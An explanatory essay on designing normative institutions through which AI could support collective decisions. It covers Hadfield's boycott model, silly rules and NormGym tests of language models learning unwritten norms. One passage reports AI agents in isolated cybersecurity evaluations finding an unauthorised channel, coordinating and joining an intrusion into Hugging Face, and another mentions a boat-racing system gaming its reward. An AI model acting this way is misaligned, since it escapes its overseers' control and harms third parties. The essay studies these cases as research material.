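# Normative Institutions for AI: Designing the Bodies and Rules Through Which AI Could Support Collective Decisions

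## What a normative institution is, and why people want to design them for AI

A normative institution is a body or shared practice that establishes which behaviour is acceptable in a group. Courts and legislatures are examples, but an unwritten custom can also be one. Some researchers in law, economics and computer science think that AI systems should take guidance from institutions like these, and that people will need to build new ones to provide it. They argue that nobody can write down in advance how a system should behave in every situation it will meet. If they are right, the system needs another source of guidance for situations its instructions don't cover.

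### Preferences, values, norms and institutions

The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, uses the example of an office where somebody has left the milk out in the kitchen. Suppose one worker, Ana, would rather have cold milk than warm milk in her coffee. That is a preference: one person's ranking of two options. Nearly everyone in the office thinks colleagues should be considerate, which is a value, a broad ideal that does not by itself settle what to do with a carton. "Put the milk back when you've finished" is a norm: a rule of behaviour for a particular setting, which people mostly keep and grumble about when others break it. (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, draw the line between norms and values in much the same place.)

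Then somebody leaves out a carton of long-life oat milk, and the office has to decide whether the norm covers it. The conversation that follows is an institution in Hadfield's sense. Such conversations have their own rules for how people may argue, and over time they settle into a predictable pattern.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, emphasize that a norm is a durable pattern in a group and does not reduce to the preferences of its individual members. For example, everyone in an office might like cold milk, but there may still be no norm about putting it back in the fridge if nobody minds fetching a new carton. The paper adds that some apparent preferences are responses to norms. Ana may "prefer" to put the milk back because she has already guessed what her colleagues will say if she doesn't.

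### North's rules of the game and Ostrom's three levels

Economists and political scientists studied institutions long before anyone applied the word to AI, and some of them use it differently. In his 1992 essay *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, Douglass North called institutions "the rules of the game in a society". He meant formal rules such as statutes, informal constraints such as conventions and personal codes of conduct, and the way people enforce both. Organisations such as firms, parties and schools are the players. North would count a court as a player and its procedures as part of the rules, whereas Hadfield calls both institutions. Her looser usage suits AI, where one project may involve both drafting a rule and setting up the panel that interprets it.

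In *Institutions*, North (1991) also explains why people need institutions. People cooperate fairly easily when they are few, deal with each other repeatedly and know one another's record. Long-distance trade removed those conditions, and merchants came to rely on notaries, standard weights and measures, and merchant courts.

AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act over many steps on someone's behalf, resemble the distant merchants more than the villagers. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Petter Törnberg (2026) points out that an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, which makes reputation less effective as a constraint. Törnberg therefore wants identifiable people or organisations to bear responsibility. He treats theories of human institutions only as a starting point, since nobody yet knows how well they apply to agents.

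Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities govern shared fisheries and irrigation systems, sorted decisions by level. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, gives the definitions, and the office kitchen can illustrate them:

- **Operational:** people take practical decisions within the existing rules. Ana pours the milk and puts it back.
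- **Collective-choice:** people make the rules that govern those decisions. A staff meeting agrees that whoever finishes the carton buys the next one.
- **Constitutional:** people settle who makes such rules, and by what procedure. The staff meeting has the say, and the office manager does not.

Ostrom's school also distinguishes norms from rules. Both specify who may, must or must not do something, and under what conditions. A rule adds an "or else", a sanction that somebody is responsible for imposing. The milk norm becomes a rule when the office manager becomes responsible for cancelling the milk order if cartons keep going sour.

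The levels matter for AI because an agent may be free to make decisions at one level but not at another. Törnberg would let agents choose how to pursue a task, while people keep authority over collective purposes and acceptable risks and answer to those affected for how they use that authority. McGinnis is wary of the word "design" because it suggests that analysts stand outside a community and can give it unbiased advice, when their proposals are part of the process by which institutions change. This concern is quite relevant to AI companies, which would have to follow whatever rules they propose.

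### Two roles for AI

AI can help people with a collective decision that they still make themselves, for example by sorting thousands of responses to a public consultation or drafting a statement that a divided group might accept. AI agents can also act for someone, by buying, hiring or negotiating, and must then follow what the community has decided. Hadfield insists that aligning an agent with human institutions does not give it a vote or a seat on a jury, and that whether agents should ever have those is a separate choice.

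The two roles affect each other. What a group decides with a helper's assistance can become the standard that an actor has to follow, so a slant in the helper's summary could affect the conduct of every agent that relies on that standard. In turn, large numbers of working agents are likely to create doubtful cases faster than committees and courts can hear them, which gives people a reason to want AI help in reaching or predicting judgments.

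Agents can develop conventions among themselves, too. Törnberg opens with a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking the agents one at a time would have missed much of what mattered. The incident doesn't show whether a designed institution would have stopped them. Törnberg proposes to study such questions by experiment, putting matched populations of agents under different rules. Research on norms and organisational structures for software agents predates today's agents. *Institutional AI* (2026) traces two decades of this work, including simulations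 that use Ostrom's concepts.

### Why instructions run out

Suppose a large retailer has an AI agent choose its suppliers. With hundreds of products and perhaps thousands of firms, staff can't check each choice. The retailer tells the agent to decide by price, quality and each supplier's record on deliveries and warranties. The agent then reads a message from a local elected official urging the retailer to drop a particular supplier. In one version, the supplier opposed the official's re-election. In another, the official alleges that the supplier treats its workers unfairly. In a third, the supplier insulted a wealthy local resident.

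The retailer's instructions don't cover any of this, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine. Economists call an agreement that covers every action in every circumstance a complete contingent contract, and they accept that people can hardly ever write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Sometimes drafters don't think of a contingency, or decide it isn't worth writing down. Some terms would depend on facts a court couldn't verify. And sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or expect a judge to know more later than they know now.

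The same reasons apply to a reward function, the formula that scores each action an AI system could take in each situation during training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle through the point-scoring targets without finishing the race.

If the retailer added a line telling the agent to ignore politicians, the agent would also ignore an official who passes on a genuine safety warning. Each new line settles some cases and raises new ones. Tighter targets can even make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show this with an example from the economics of incentives. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they will teach to the test and neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, an agent scored on price and delivery times will tend to neglect whatever the score leaves out.

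People fill the gaps in incomplete contracts by looking outside them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow a standard example from AI safety, a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker paid by the box walks around the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or fire her, that other people would hear about it, and that she would feel foolish. Lawyers would say that her contract has an implied term about vases, which she finds in the law and customs around her.

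An agent built on a 2026 language model would very probably spare the vase too, since it has learned a lot about how people treat vases. The example still shows where the missing term comes from, but the argument now needs harder cases to support it.

Those cases exist because the outside norms are also incomplete. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's variations on the story, the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need at once, or the vase is sacred to the very people who need the equipment. The official's message likewise contains a clear case and a less clear one. Most people in a democracy would think it wrong to drop a supplier for backing the other candidate. The allegation about workers is harder to judge. Many people admire a firm that refuses to buy from an abusive employer, but here there is only an accusation, from a politician who may have his own motives. Local custom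 may not settle the question, and a statute written in general terms may not cover it.

So communities keep bodies that settle doubtful cases. In Hadfield's account, small groups could resolve their disagreements by talking around the fire. As groups grew and newcomers joined, there were more disagreements than talk could resolve, and people turned to elders and, much later, to courts. Whether each person follows a ruling depends on what they expect the others to punish. On this view, the purchasing agent needs access to something similar, and one proposal is a Model Specification Institution, a public or voluntary body that would write, interpret and update standards for AI models by democratically set procedures.

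The rulings of such a body will also be incomplete, but the body can wait for an unforeseen case to arise and decide it once the facts are known. Economists give the same reason for sometimes leaving a gap for a judge to fill.

The weaker step in the argument is from "agents need outside norms" to "people must build new institutions for agents". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made only the first claim, conjecturing that any robust solution to the alignment problem will have to draw on norms from outside the system's own reward. They explicitly left open whether robots would need specialised legal institutions. The second claim needs a further premise, which Hadfield supplies in her talk, that existing institutions may be hard for AI agents to read and too slow for them. This is plausible for a court that takes a year to rule, but less obviously true of the large body of law and commentary that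 a model can already search in seconds.

### What the other side can say

Hadfield aims this argument at two common ways of aligning AI. The first collects and combines individual preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two responses, A and B, and a reward model learns a score r for each, so that

P(rater prefers A) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Developers then train the language model towards high-scoring responses. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The pooled score is the same whether everyone leans mildly towards A or people are in dispute, with 73% sure of A and 27% sure of B.

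A listener at Hadfield's talk defended the use of raters, arguing that they already know their society's norms, so their answers should convey those norms to the model. Hadfield agreed that raters have a picture of these norms but said it goes out of date. Her example was mask-wearing during the COVID pandemic, when opinion about acceptable behaviour kept shifting. Defenders of using raters can answer that developers can collect new ratings and retrain the model. They can also point out that every democracy relies on elections, which count preferences.

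The second approach gives the model a written constitution. In Anthropic's version, constitutional AI, developers write down principles and train the model to judge its own responses against them. Hadfield objects that a constitution works only alongside institutions that interpret it. A phrase like "due process" has to be general to last, and it gets its meaning from procedures that determine what counts as evidence, who may argue and how nine judges resolve a disagreement. She gives the example of an image model whose developer had taught it that drawing only white men was bad. When a user asked for German soldiers of 1943, the model applied that principle anyway. She thinks a human illustrator would have known better or asked what the pictures were for.

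Defenders have good replies here too. A developer can revise the document, and a capable model can reason from general principles to cases that nobody listed. For example, a principle against letting political pressure decide commercial choices is enough to settle the first version of the official's message without a court. This second reply gets stronger as models improve.

Principles and careful reasoning can't settle every question. Two careful reasoners could start from the same principles and disagree about acting on an unproven allegation. Neither could work out by better reasoning which answer a community has adopted, just as a driver can't work out that way which side of the road to use. Revising the principles also requires somebody to decide what the new text will be. A developer that hears complaints, rules on hard cases and publishes amendments has already begun to run an institution.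 People who favour reasoning from principles and people who favour institutions are therefore closer than they sound, and much of their remaining disagreement is about who should run the institution and on what terms. Stańczak and colleagues suggest treating the gaps in a model's objectives as an opportunity for the people affected to help shape its behaviour.

Arguments about those terms often involve legitimacy and accountability. Power is legitimate in one sense if it is rightful, and in a second, sociological sense if the people subject to it believe it is rightful. A panel of retailers could have either kind of legitimacy without the other, for example if suppliers trusted it when it didn't deserve their trust. Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. If the purchasing agent drops a supplier on the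 official's word, a specific person or firm has to answer for that.

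## How shared judgments and ordinary sanctions hold a norm in place

A sanction is any penalty that people impose on someone for breaking a norm. Most are undramatic. Common examples are criticism, mockery, and a retailer's decision to stop buying from a supplier. Courts and police impose only a small share of sanctions. Ordinary people impose the rest, and they often go to some trouble to punish a wrong done to somebody else. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2011) model why people would do this and how they come to punish the same things. Hadfield's later proposals for AI are based on this model.

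### Why the model starts from punishment

Theories of law often begin by asking why people obey, and Hadfield and Weingast object that the usual answers assume what needs explaining. One is that a government can force people to obey. But medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California kept a good deal of order without a central enforcer, and even a strong government relies on officers who choose to arrest and judges who choose to convict. The other is that people have a taste for fairness or for following the law, which doesn't explain where that taste came from.

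A theory that can explain why people punish needs little more to explain why they obey, because anyone who expects the penalty to exceed the gain will avoid the act. The model therefore assumes only that its actors are self-interested. They don't have to be human, which is why Hadfield thinks the model can be extended to AI agents.

*A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes most motivation to follow norms as a mixture of fear of punishment and endorsement of the norm for its own sake. A human community may therefore keep a norm going in conditions where purely self-interested agents would let it lapse. This doesn't refute the model, which is meant to show that self-interest can be enough to sustain a norm.

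### Two buyers and a seller

In the model, two buyers repeatedly buy from the same seller and pay in advance. Sometimes the seller gets a chance to cut a corner, perhaps by delivering late or using cheaper packaging. Each buyer has its own view of what counts as cheating, which neither the seller nor the other buyer can predict. For example, a two-day delay may be disastrous for a manufacturer that keeps no spare stock but trivial for other buyers. No court can fine the seller, so a buyer can only respond by staying away for a round. That hurts the buyer too, since even an unreliable seller is worth buying from.

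Here is an illustration with invented numbers. The seller gains 3 by cheating one buyer and loses 2 for each buyer who then leaves. If one buyer leaves, the seller is still 1 ahead. If both leave, it is 1 behind. Only a joint boycott deters it. (In Hadfield and Weingast's notation, cheating saves the seller c and each departing buyer costs it δ(P − c), where P is the price and δ is the weight it puts on next period's income. They assume that c lies between δ(P − c) and twice that amount.)

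Each buyer's payoff depends on what the other does:

| | The other boycotts | The other keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| **Boycott** | 1 | −1 |
| **Keep buying** | 0 | 0 |

The 1 is the value of future honest dealing minus the value of the purchase given up now, and the −1 is the loss of that purchase without any future honest dealing in return.

An equilibrium is an outcome that nobody can improve on by changing their own choice alone. This game has two. If both buyers are boycotting, one who drops out goes from 1 to 0. If neither is, one who starts alone goes from 0 to −1. The buyers could get stuck in the second equilibrium even though both prefer the first. If a buyer thinks the other will join with probability p, boycotting is worth

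p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only when p is greater than one half.

Suppose the first buyer complains about a late delivery. The second can't tell whether the complaint is fair, and the first knows this, so each puts the chance of the other joining a boycott at 40%. Boycotting is then worth −0.2, and both keep buying. Now a merchants' guild publicly rules that the delivery was wrongful. The guild can't force anyone to act, and its ruling changes none of the payoffs in the table, but each buyer knows that the other has heard it. If that raises p to 70%, boycotting is worth 0.4 and both boycott. A seller who expects this won't cheat, so observers will see little punishment when the system works well.

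The guild is a classification institution, which is anything that labels acts as punishable or not for a whole group. An unwritten custom can be one too. Hadfield and Weingast use the term "normative social order" for a stable pattern in which people punish the acts that the institution labels wrong, and therefore mostly avoid committing them.

### Why punish a wrong done to someone else?

The illustration assumes that a joint boycott is worth 1 to each buyer. Hadfield and Weingast have to derive that value, because their buyers don't care about each other. The second buyer gives up a purchase because it wants the same protection when its own turn comes. It also knows that the others are watching. They can't see directly whether the guild's rulings still suit it, so if it skips a boycott, they conclude that the rulings don't. The seller and the other buyer then stop expecting joint boycotts,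 and everyone loses the protection.

The rulings don't have to suit a buyer perfectly. Let V be what the goods are worth to it, θ the chance that an undeterred seller cheats it in any round, and r the share of those wrongs that the guild would also call wrongful. A boycott costs one round's expected profit, (1 − θ)V − P, and buys protection worth rθV in every later round. If the other buyer is certain to join, the model's assumptions imply that boycotting pays when

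[δ / (1 − δ)] × rθV ≥ (1 − θ)V − P.

With V = 10, P = 6 and θ = 0.2, the boycott costs 2 and the protection is worth 2r a round. A patient buyer with δ = 0.9 will join as long as the guild agrees with it on at least one wrong in nine. An impatient buyer with δ = 0.5 will join only if the guild agrees with it every time. People can therefore support an institution they often disagree with if they expect to be around long enough to benefit. An AI agent that its operator will delete after one task can't expect that. This adds to Törnberg's case for holding identifiable people or firms responsible, since they will still be around after the task ends.

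The model is weaker on large groups. When there are two hundred buyers instead of two, the boycott no longer needs every one of them, so each can leave it to the others. Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge this and conjecture, but haven't proved, that a free rider would still lose something, because staying out of the boycott would make others doubt that the system was still working.

Some laboratory evidence supports the idea that punishment works better when people know what it is for. In the *Punish and Voice* experiment, players could contribute to a common pot and, depending on the version of the game, punish one another, send messages, or do both. Punishment promoted cooperation more effectively when it was combined with a message about the norm. However, the players sent those messages themselves, so the experiment didn't test a separate body like the guild.

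### What the institution has to be like

A guild that ruled by whim would not raise anyone's p above one half. Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why legal systems have features such as clarity and stability, which they call legal attributes. Their list overlaps heavily with the legal philosopher Lon Fuller's 1964 list of eight features, which he argued a system of rules must more or less have to count as law.

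| Attribute | What goes wrong for the boycott without it | On Fuller's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Nobody can list every future delivery, so buyers can't work out how a new case would be decided. | Yes |
| Publicity | A buyer who has heard the ruling can't assume that the other has. | Yes |
| Clarity and consistency | Two buyers read the same ruling differently, and one boycotts alone. | Yes (as two features) |
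| Stability | Giving up a purchase today buys protection under rules that may soon be gone. | Yes |
| Applying to future conduct | The seller can't avoid acts that become wrongful only afterwards. | Yes |
| Match between rules as announced and as applied | Announcements no longer help anyone predict rulings. | Yes |
| A single recognised authority | Two guilds give different answers and split the boycott. | No |
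| Coverage of everyone whose help is needed | A buyer whose complaints never count has no reason to join. | No |
| Neutral, impersonal reasoning | Rulings depend on who is judging, so outsiders can't predict them. | No |
| Open process | A buyer with unusual needs can't get them considered, and expects little protection. | No |

Fuller's remaining feature is that rules must not demand the impossible. Hadfield and Weingast don't derive it, but the same reasoning would cover it, since a seller who will be boycotted no matter what they do has no reason to behave well.

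Legal philosophers tend to defend these features because people need rules they can follow, or because the features restrain the powerful. But in the boycott model, the institution needs them to recruit volunteers. A ruler with a large enough police force could do without many of them, which is why Hadfield and Weingast suspect that a system relying only on central force would drift towards dictatorship.

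The formal result is that an institution producing clear, unique rulings can sustain the boycott equilibrium if each buyer finds those rulings close enough to its own judgments. The arguments for neutrality and open process are informal. It is not known how much ambiguity the equilibrium could survive, but Hadfield and Weingast expect the limit to be fairly low. Once buyers may have misread a ruling, nobody can tell whether a buyer who doesn't join a boycott has given up on the system or made an honest mistake.

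### Changing a rule without losing order

Norms that rest only on custom are hard to change deliberately. If the two buyers have always tolerated late deliveries and both now want to stop, whoever boycotts first risks doing it alone and losing 1. Each waits for the other, so the custom survives even though neither buyer wants it.

A guild can announce that late delivery will be wrongful from next month. All the buyers learn of the change together, and each knows that the others have. They already boycott anyone who does what the guild calls wrongful, so they don't need a new habit to enforce the new rule. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a related point when he distinguished rules about conduct from rules about how to make and change rules. He thought a society with only rules about conduct could adapt only slowly.

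The guild can't use this power freely. Buyers will follow a new rule only while the rulings as a whole still protect them well enough, and frequent changes give them little reason to make sacrifices now for the sake of later protection. An institution that issues standards for AI agents would face the same limits. It could publish an update every hour, but the people and firms expected to act on it would need time to learn of it and to see that others had learned of it too.

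### Silly rules

Many norms seem to do no good. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call a rule "silly" if obeying it brings no direct material benefit to others. A dress code is silly in this sense, but a speed limit isn't. People who follow silly rules often care deeply about them.

Their example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. They killed most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An AI system that learned arrow-making by watching, and kept only the steps that help an arrow fly, would break the same norms he does.

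Enforcing petty rules uses up time and goodwill, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it also provides information. If hardly anyone steals, people have few chances to find out whether theft would still be punished. Having many petty rules gives them more chances to see whether their neighbours still enforce rules.

They tested this with simulated groups of 100 agents. In each round the agents paired off, a rule came up, and an outsider broke it unless the bystander in the pair was a punisher. If the rule was important, the other agent in the pair gained 1 when the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 otherwise. If the rule was silly, that agent gained and lost nothing. Punishers paid a small cost each round to signal that they would act. Any agent could quit the group for good and get 0, so staying was worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers. Nobody knew the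 true share, and agents revised their estimates as they went. Silly interactions came on top of the important ones and didn't replace them. The researchers ran 1,000 groups in each setting:

- **Confident members, 60% punishers.** Silly rules were a pure cost here. Groups with many of them shrank and collapsed more often.
- **Shaken members, still 60% punishers.** Agents still guessed 60%, but held the guess as loosely as if they had seen 2 interactions and not 50. Meeting a single non-punisher would pull such an agent's estimate down to 40%, compared with 59% for a confident one. When signalling was cheap, about three quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions were silly survived 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members before they stabilised, if they survived at all.
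- **Shaken members, 40% punishers.** Membership was now a bad deal, and groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

The last result matters for interpreting the others because it shows that silly rules helped members find out quickly whether their group was still worth belonging to, rather than holding the group together.

These agents knew every rule from the start and could punish at will. In 2022, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, studied agents that had to learn both to follow rules and to enforce them. The researchers trained populations of 12 neural-network agents, 8 at a time, to gather coloured berries in a small two-dimensional world. The agents saw only pixels and began by moving at random. A berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after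 eating it an agent got only 1 point per berry. Agents could also zap each other, in which case the zapper lost 20 points and the target lost 35. When an agent ate a forbidden berry, it appeared in a different colour to the others, and zapping it then earned a net 15 points.

When no berry was forbidden, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous one, because the harm came too long after they ate it. When the poisonous berry was forbidden, they learned to avoid it, and the group's total reward rose even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Forbidding a harmless berry as well led agents to avoid the poisonous one sooner and more reliably, and for a period in the middle of training it raised the group's total reward above what the single rule achieved. The researchers attribute this to punishing being a general skill. An agent that has practised chasing and zapping rule-breakers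 can do it for any rule, whereas it has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. The extra rule gave the agents more practice at punishing, and as they punished better, everyone learned to comply.

To check this, the researchers placed trained agents alone in an empty room with one object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to zap a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, an earlier preprint by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), varied the conditions. The extra rule tended to help more when more agents shared the world and when the poison was harder to identify, though the benefit did not increase steadily.

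Neither simulation shows how a classification institution arises, because the researchers supplied the rules in both. In the berry world they also supplied a generous reward for punishing, which is the very thing that Hadfield and Weingast set out to explain. Köster and colleagues say plainly that their result doesn't establish why silly rules evolved in human societies. The benefit to the group's total reward also faded by the end of training. (*Reading the Room* (2026) has since tested language models on 48 arbitrary norms.)

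The difficulty for AI agents is to tell important rules from silly ones without dismissing the silly ones. An agent that gives every rule equal weight will choose badly when it can't keep them all. In an emergency, it should break the dress code before it endangers anyone. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of machines, such as self-driving cars, ignored silly rules altogether. People might lose some of their everyday evidence of whether the important rules still hold, though nobody has measured this.

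### A stable order can be an unjust one

A town could boycott every shopkeeper who serves a despised minority. The rule might be general, public, clear and stable, and the boycott would work as the model predicts. Hadfield and Weingast give a similar case. If two elite buyers can deter the seller together, the institution need not recognise wrongs done to a third buyer who is a peasant. It has to protect only the people whose help it needs to punish the seller.

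Hadfield and her collaborators want AI agents to join in sanctions, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. Otherwise, firms would have less reason to obey the law as agents replace human trading partners. But if agents came to do most of the refusing, the institution could lose many people's support and still function.

They answer the charge of injustice with popular control. They define a democratic order as one whose main classification institution reflects the equal worth of the order's members, who ultimately control the institution and can rebuild it. That standard is sensible, but it comes from democratic theory, not from the boycott model. In the model, an order would be just as stable without popular control wherever the excluded group's help wasn't needed. Popular control also leaves the old problem that a majority can use an institution against its neighbours.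 The model helps explain how a just order might last, but people need other arguments to decide which orders are just.

Norms often change because someone breaks them, puts up with the sanctions and wins others over. Agents that sanctioned every breach would also make this kind of reform harder. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines trained on text such as children's stories may keep recently outdated norms alive. An agent that consulted a current institution would avoid some of this problem, but only after the institution had updated its judgments.

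### One scheme for many communities

The boycott works only if buyers agree on whether the seller did wrong, but people in modern societies disagree about a great deal. Hadfield and her collaborators reply that jurisdictions can be nested. Families, workplaces, religious groups and cities each have their own classification institutions, and a higher institution decides where each has authority. In the United States, a religious group may shun members for dressing immodestly, but it may not abuse children, even if its own rules allow it.

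Nesting works when people accept the body that draws the boundaries. It works less well when they disagree about the boundaries themselves, as when a shopkeeper's religious convictions conflict with a customer's right to equal service. AI agents will meet many such cases, because an agent in one country may buy from a supplier in a second for customers in a third. Nesting requires an institution with authority over all three countries, and for many questions no such institution exists.

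### When sanctions turn into mob punishment

Ordinary people don't always punish in the measured way the model assumes. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites experiments in which people angered by unrelated videos punished more than people in a happy mood. It also argues that much enforcement may come from simple discomfort with unfamiliar behaviour. That would make newcomers and eccentrics easy targets.

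The legal attributes offer some protection. In the model, people act only on a predictable public ruling from a neutral body that will hear the accused. A mob usually acts without such a ruling. But the ruling only labels an act wrongful or not wrongful, and the model assumes that each buyer then stays away for exactly one round. In practice, somebody has to decide how much punishment is enough. Köster and colleagues recount that in medieval Iceland, once a public meeting had declared a man an outlaw, anyone could take his property or even his life. Ten thousand customers who each cancel one order can ruin a firm over a minor lapse, even though none of them did anything excessive.

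Communities have informal rules about how to punish, and according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, these rules vary substantially between societies. An institution could also rule on how to punish, by setting limits on a boycott and labelling excessive punishment as wrongful. Thousands of AI agents reading the same ruling could all cut off a supplier within seconds, and software could sanction the agents themselves just as fast, so a limit that people apply afterwards would come too late. Hadfield and Weingast's model has no variable for the size of a sanction, so it can't be used to determine where the limit should be.

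## Can AI agents learn a community's unwritten norms?

In the boycott model, a guild announces its rulings and every buyer hears them, but real communities leave many of their norms unstated. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new care home employee who has to learn where she can walk without disturbing residents, when she may change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these rules down, so she watches the others and notices what gets people told off. A care robot would have to do the same. Two 2026 papers co-authored by Hadfield test whether language models can learn norms this way.

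### Competence and compliance

Hadfield and her collaborators distinguish two properties that an agent would need. Normative competence is the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. Normative compliance means following a community's norms even when breaking them would probably go unpunished. An agent can be competent without being compliant, as a skilled shoplifter is. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) similarly distinguishes learning what a norm requires from having a motive to follow it.

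In the formal version, a community has a settled order, θ, with three parts. A classification scheme labels each action in each situation as permissible or not, a sanctioning scheme specifies how members respond to violations, and the third part is the equilibrium behaviour that results. A newcomer doesn't know θ. It estimates how likely each possible order is and revises those estimates as it sees what people do and what they punish. Its payoff is its material gain minus the sanctions it incurs.

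Let V(π, θ) be the total payoff that an agent following policy π can expect in community θ, and let V*(θ) be the payoff of an agent that knew θ from the start. The definition of competence then amounts to

average over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)] ≤ ε,

where the average covers all the communities the agent might enter, weighted by how likely each one is. An agent that meets this condition loses no more than ε, on average, by having to learn the norms.

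How small ε can be depends on how the agent learns. Suppose a café has three doors and requires everyone to leave by a particular one, which is equally likely to be any of the three. An agent loses 20 points each time it uses a wrong door. If it can learn only from its own mistakes, it will make zero, one or two of them with equal probability, which averages to one, so its ε can't be lower than 20. An agent that first watches a few customers leave can get ε close to zero.

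The definition of compliance counts violations and ignores payoffs. Let v be 1 at any step where the classification scheme labels the agent's action impermissible, and 0 otherwise, and let γ be a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The agent's "sanction regret" is

(expected Σ γᵗvₜ for the agent) − (expected Σ γᵗvₜ for an established member).

A compliant agent has low sanction regret. A violation counts whether or not anybody notices it.

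The two measures can come apart. Say a purchasing agent can gain 5 by ignoring a small-claims judgment against its retailer, with a 1% chance of a sanction that costs 100. The expected cost is 1, so an agent that knew everything about the community and cared only about payoff would ignore the judgment every time. A newcomer that does the same is perfectly competent, and its sanction regret rises with every breach. At the other extreme, an agent that turns down every deal will break very few norms and be of no use to the retailer. (Sanction regret also counts a dress-code lapse the same as a fraud, so anyone using it in practice would probably want to weight violations by how serious they are.)

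### Fifty arbitrary norms

Li and colleagues test competence in a small two-dimensional world. A newcomer enters a café, library or other public building along with several other agents. It has two goals, such as reaching a seat and then leaving, and earns 10 points for each. A hidden norm applies to everyone. Nothing physically prevents an agent from breaking it, but any agent that does loses 20 points and is marked for one step with a red X visible to everyone.

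The 50 norms fall into four families. The first limits where agents may go ("leave only by the left door"), and the second limits how they move ("move only on even-numbered turns"). The third sets the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag away from the counter. The fourth assigns seats and space, for example by sending people in orange shirts to the top left. The researchers made the norms arbitrary because many earlier tests asked about familiar situations, and a model could pass those by recalling etiquette from its training data.

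The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are violations to observe. At every step the model records its current hypothesis about the norm and its confidence in it. The researchers then freeze the final hypothesis and run six new episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar building. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success if the agent completes its errand without violating the norm, so an agent that avoids violations by standing still fails.

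This set-up can't measure compliance, because every breach brings an immediate penalty as large as the reward for the whole errand. Even an agent that only maximized points would follow any norm it had learned.

Joint success in the café, in percent, was as follows:

| | Where to go | How to move | Queueing | Sharing space | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
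| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Claude Opus 5, the strongest model, reached 95.7% of its goals, so nearly all its failures were breaches of the norm. Its joint success rate was almost as high in unfamiliar buildings, at 51.3%, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a safe path through the café. Four smaller open-weight models scored close to zero, but they also missed at least half of their goals, so their scores are little evidence about whether they can learn norms.

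The human score of 88% is based on only the best result for each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. An average person would presumably score below 88%, and we can't tell from this figure whether Claude Opus 5 is better or worse than that person.

### Learning by offending

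The models learned mostly from their own violations. Their hypotheses improved less after they saw another agent break the norm, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol hypothesized that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty, but Sol revised the hypothesis only after it received a penalty itself. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others and making their own mistakes.

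This is a serious weakness because sanctions are partly meant to influence bystanders. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines an actor as sensitive to a sanction if remembering that somebody else incurred it, for a similar act in a similar context, makes the actor less likely to do the same. By that definition, the models in NormGym were only weakly sensitive.

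The models had some reason to treat their own violations differently from other people's. If an agent follows its hypothesis and is still penalized, the hypothesis must be wrong or incomplete, whereas someone else's violation may be consistent with it. The test also made a model's own sanctions more prominent, because the prompt pointed them out and the memory of each recent step noted whether the newcomer had incurred one. But neither point explains why Sol ignored 173 moves that contradicted its hypothesis.

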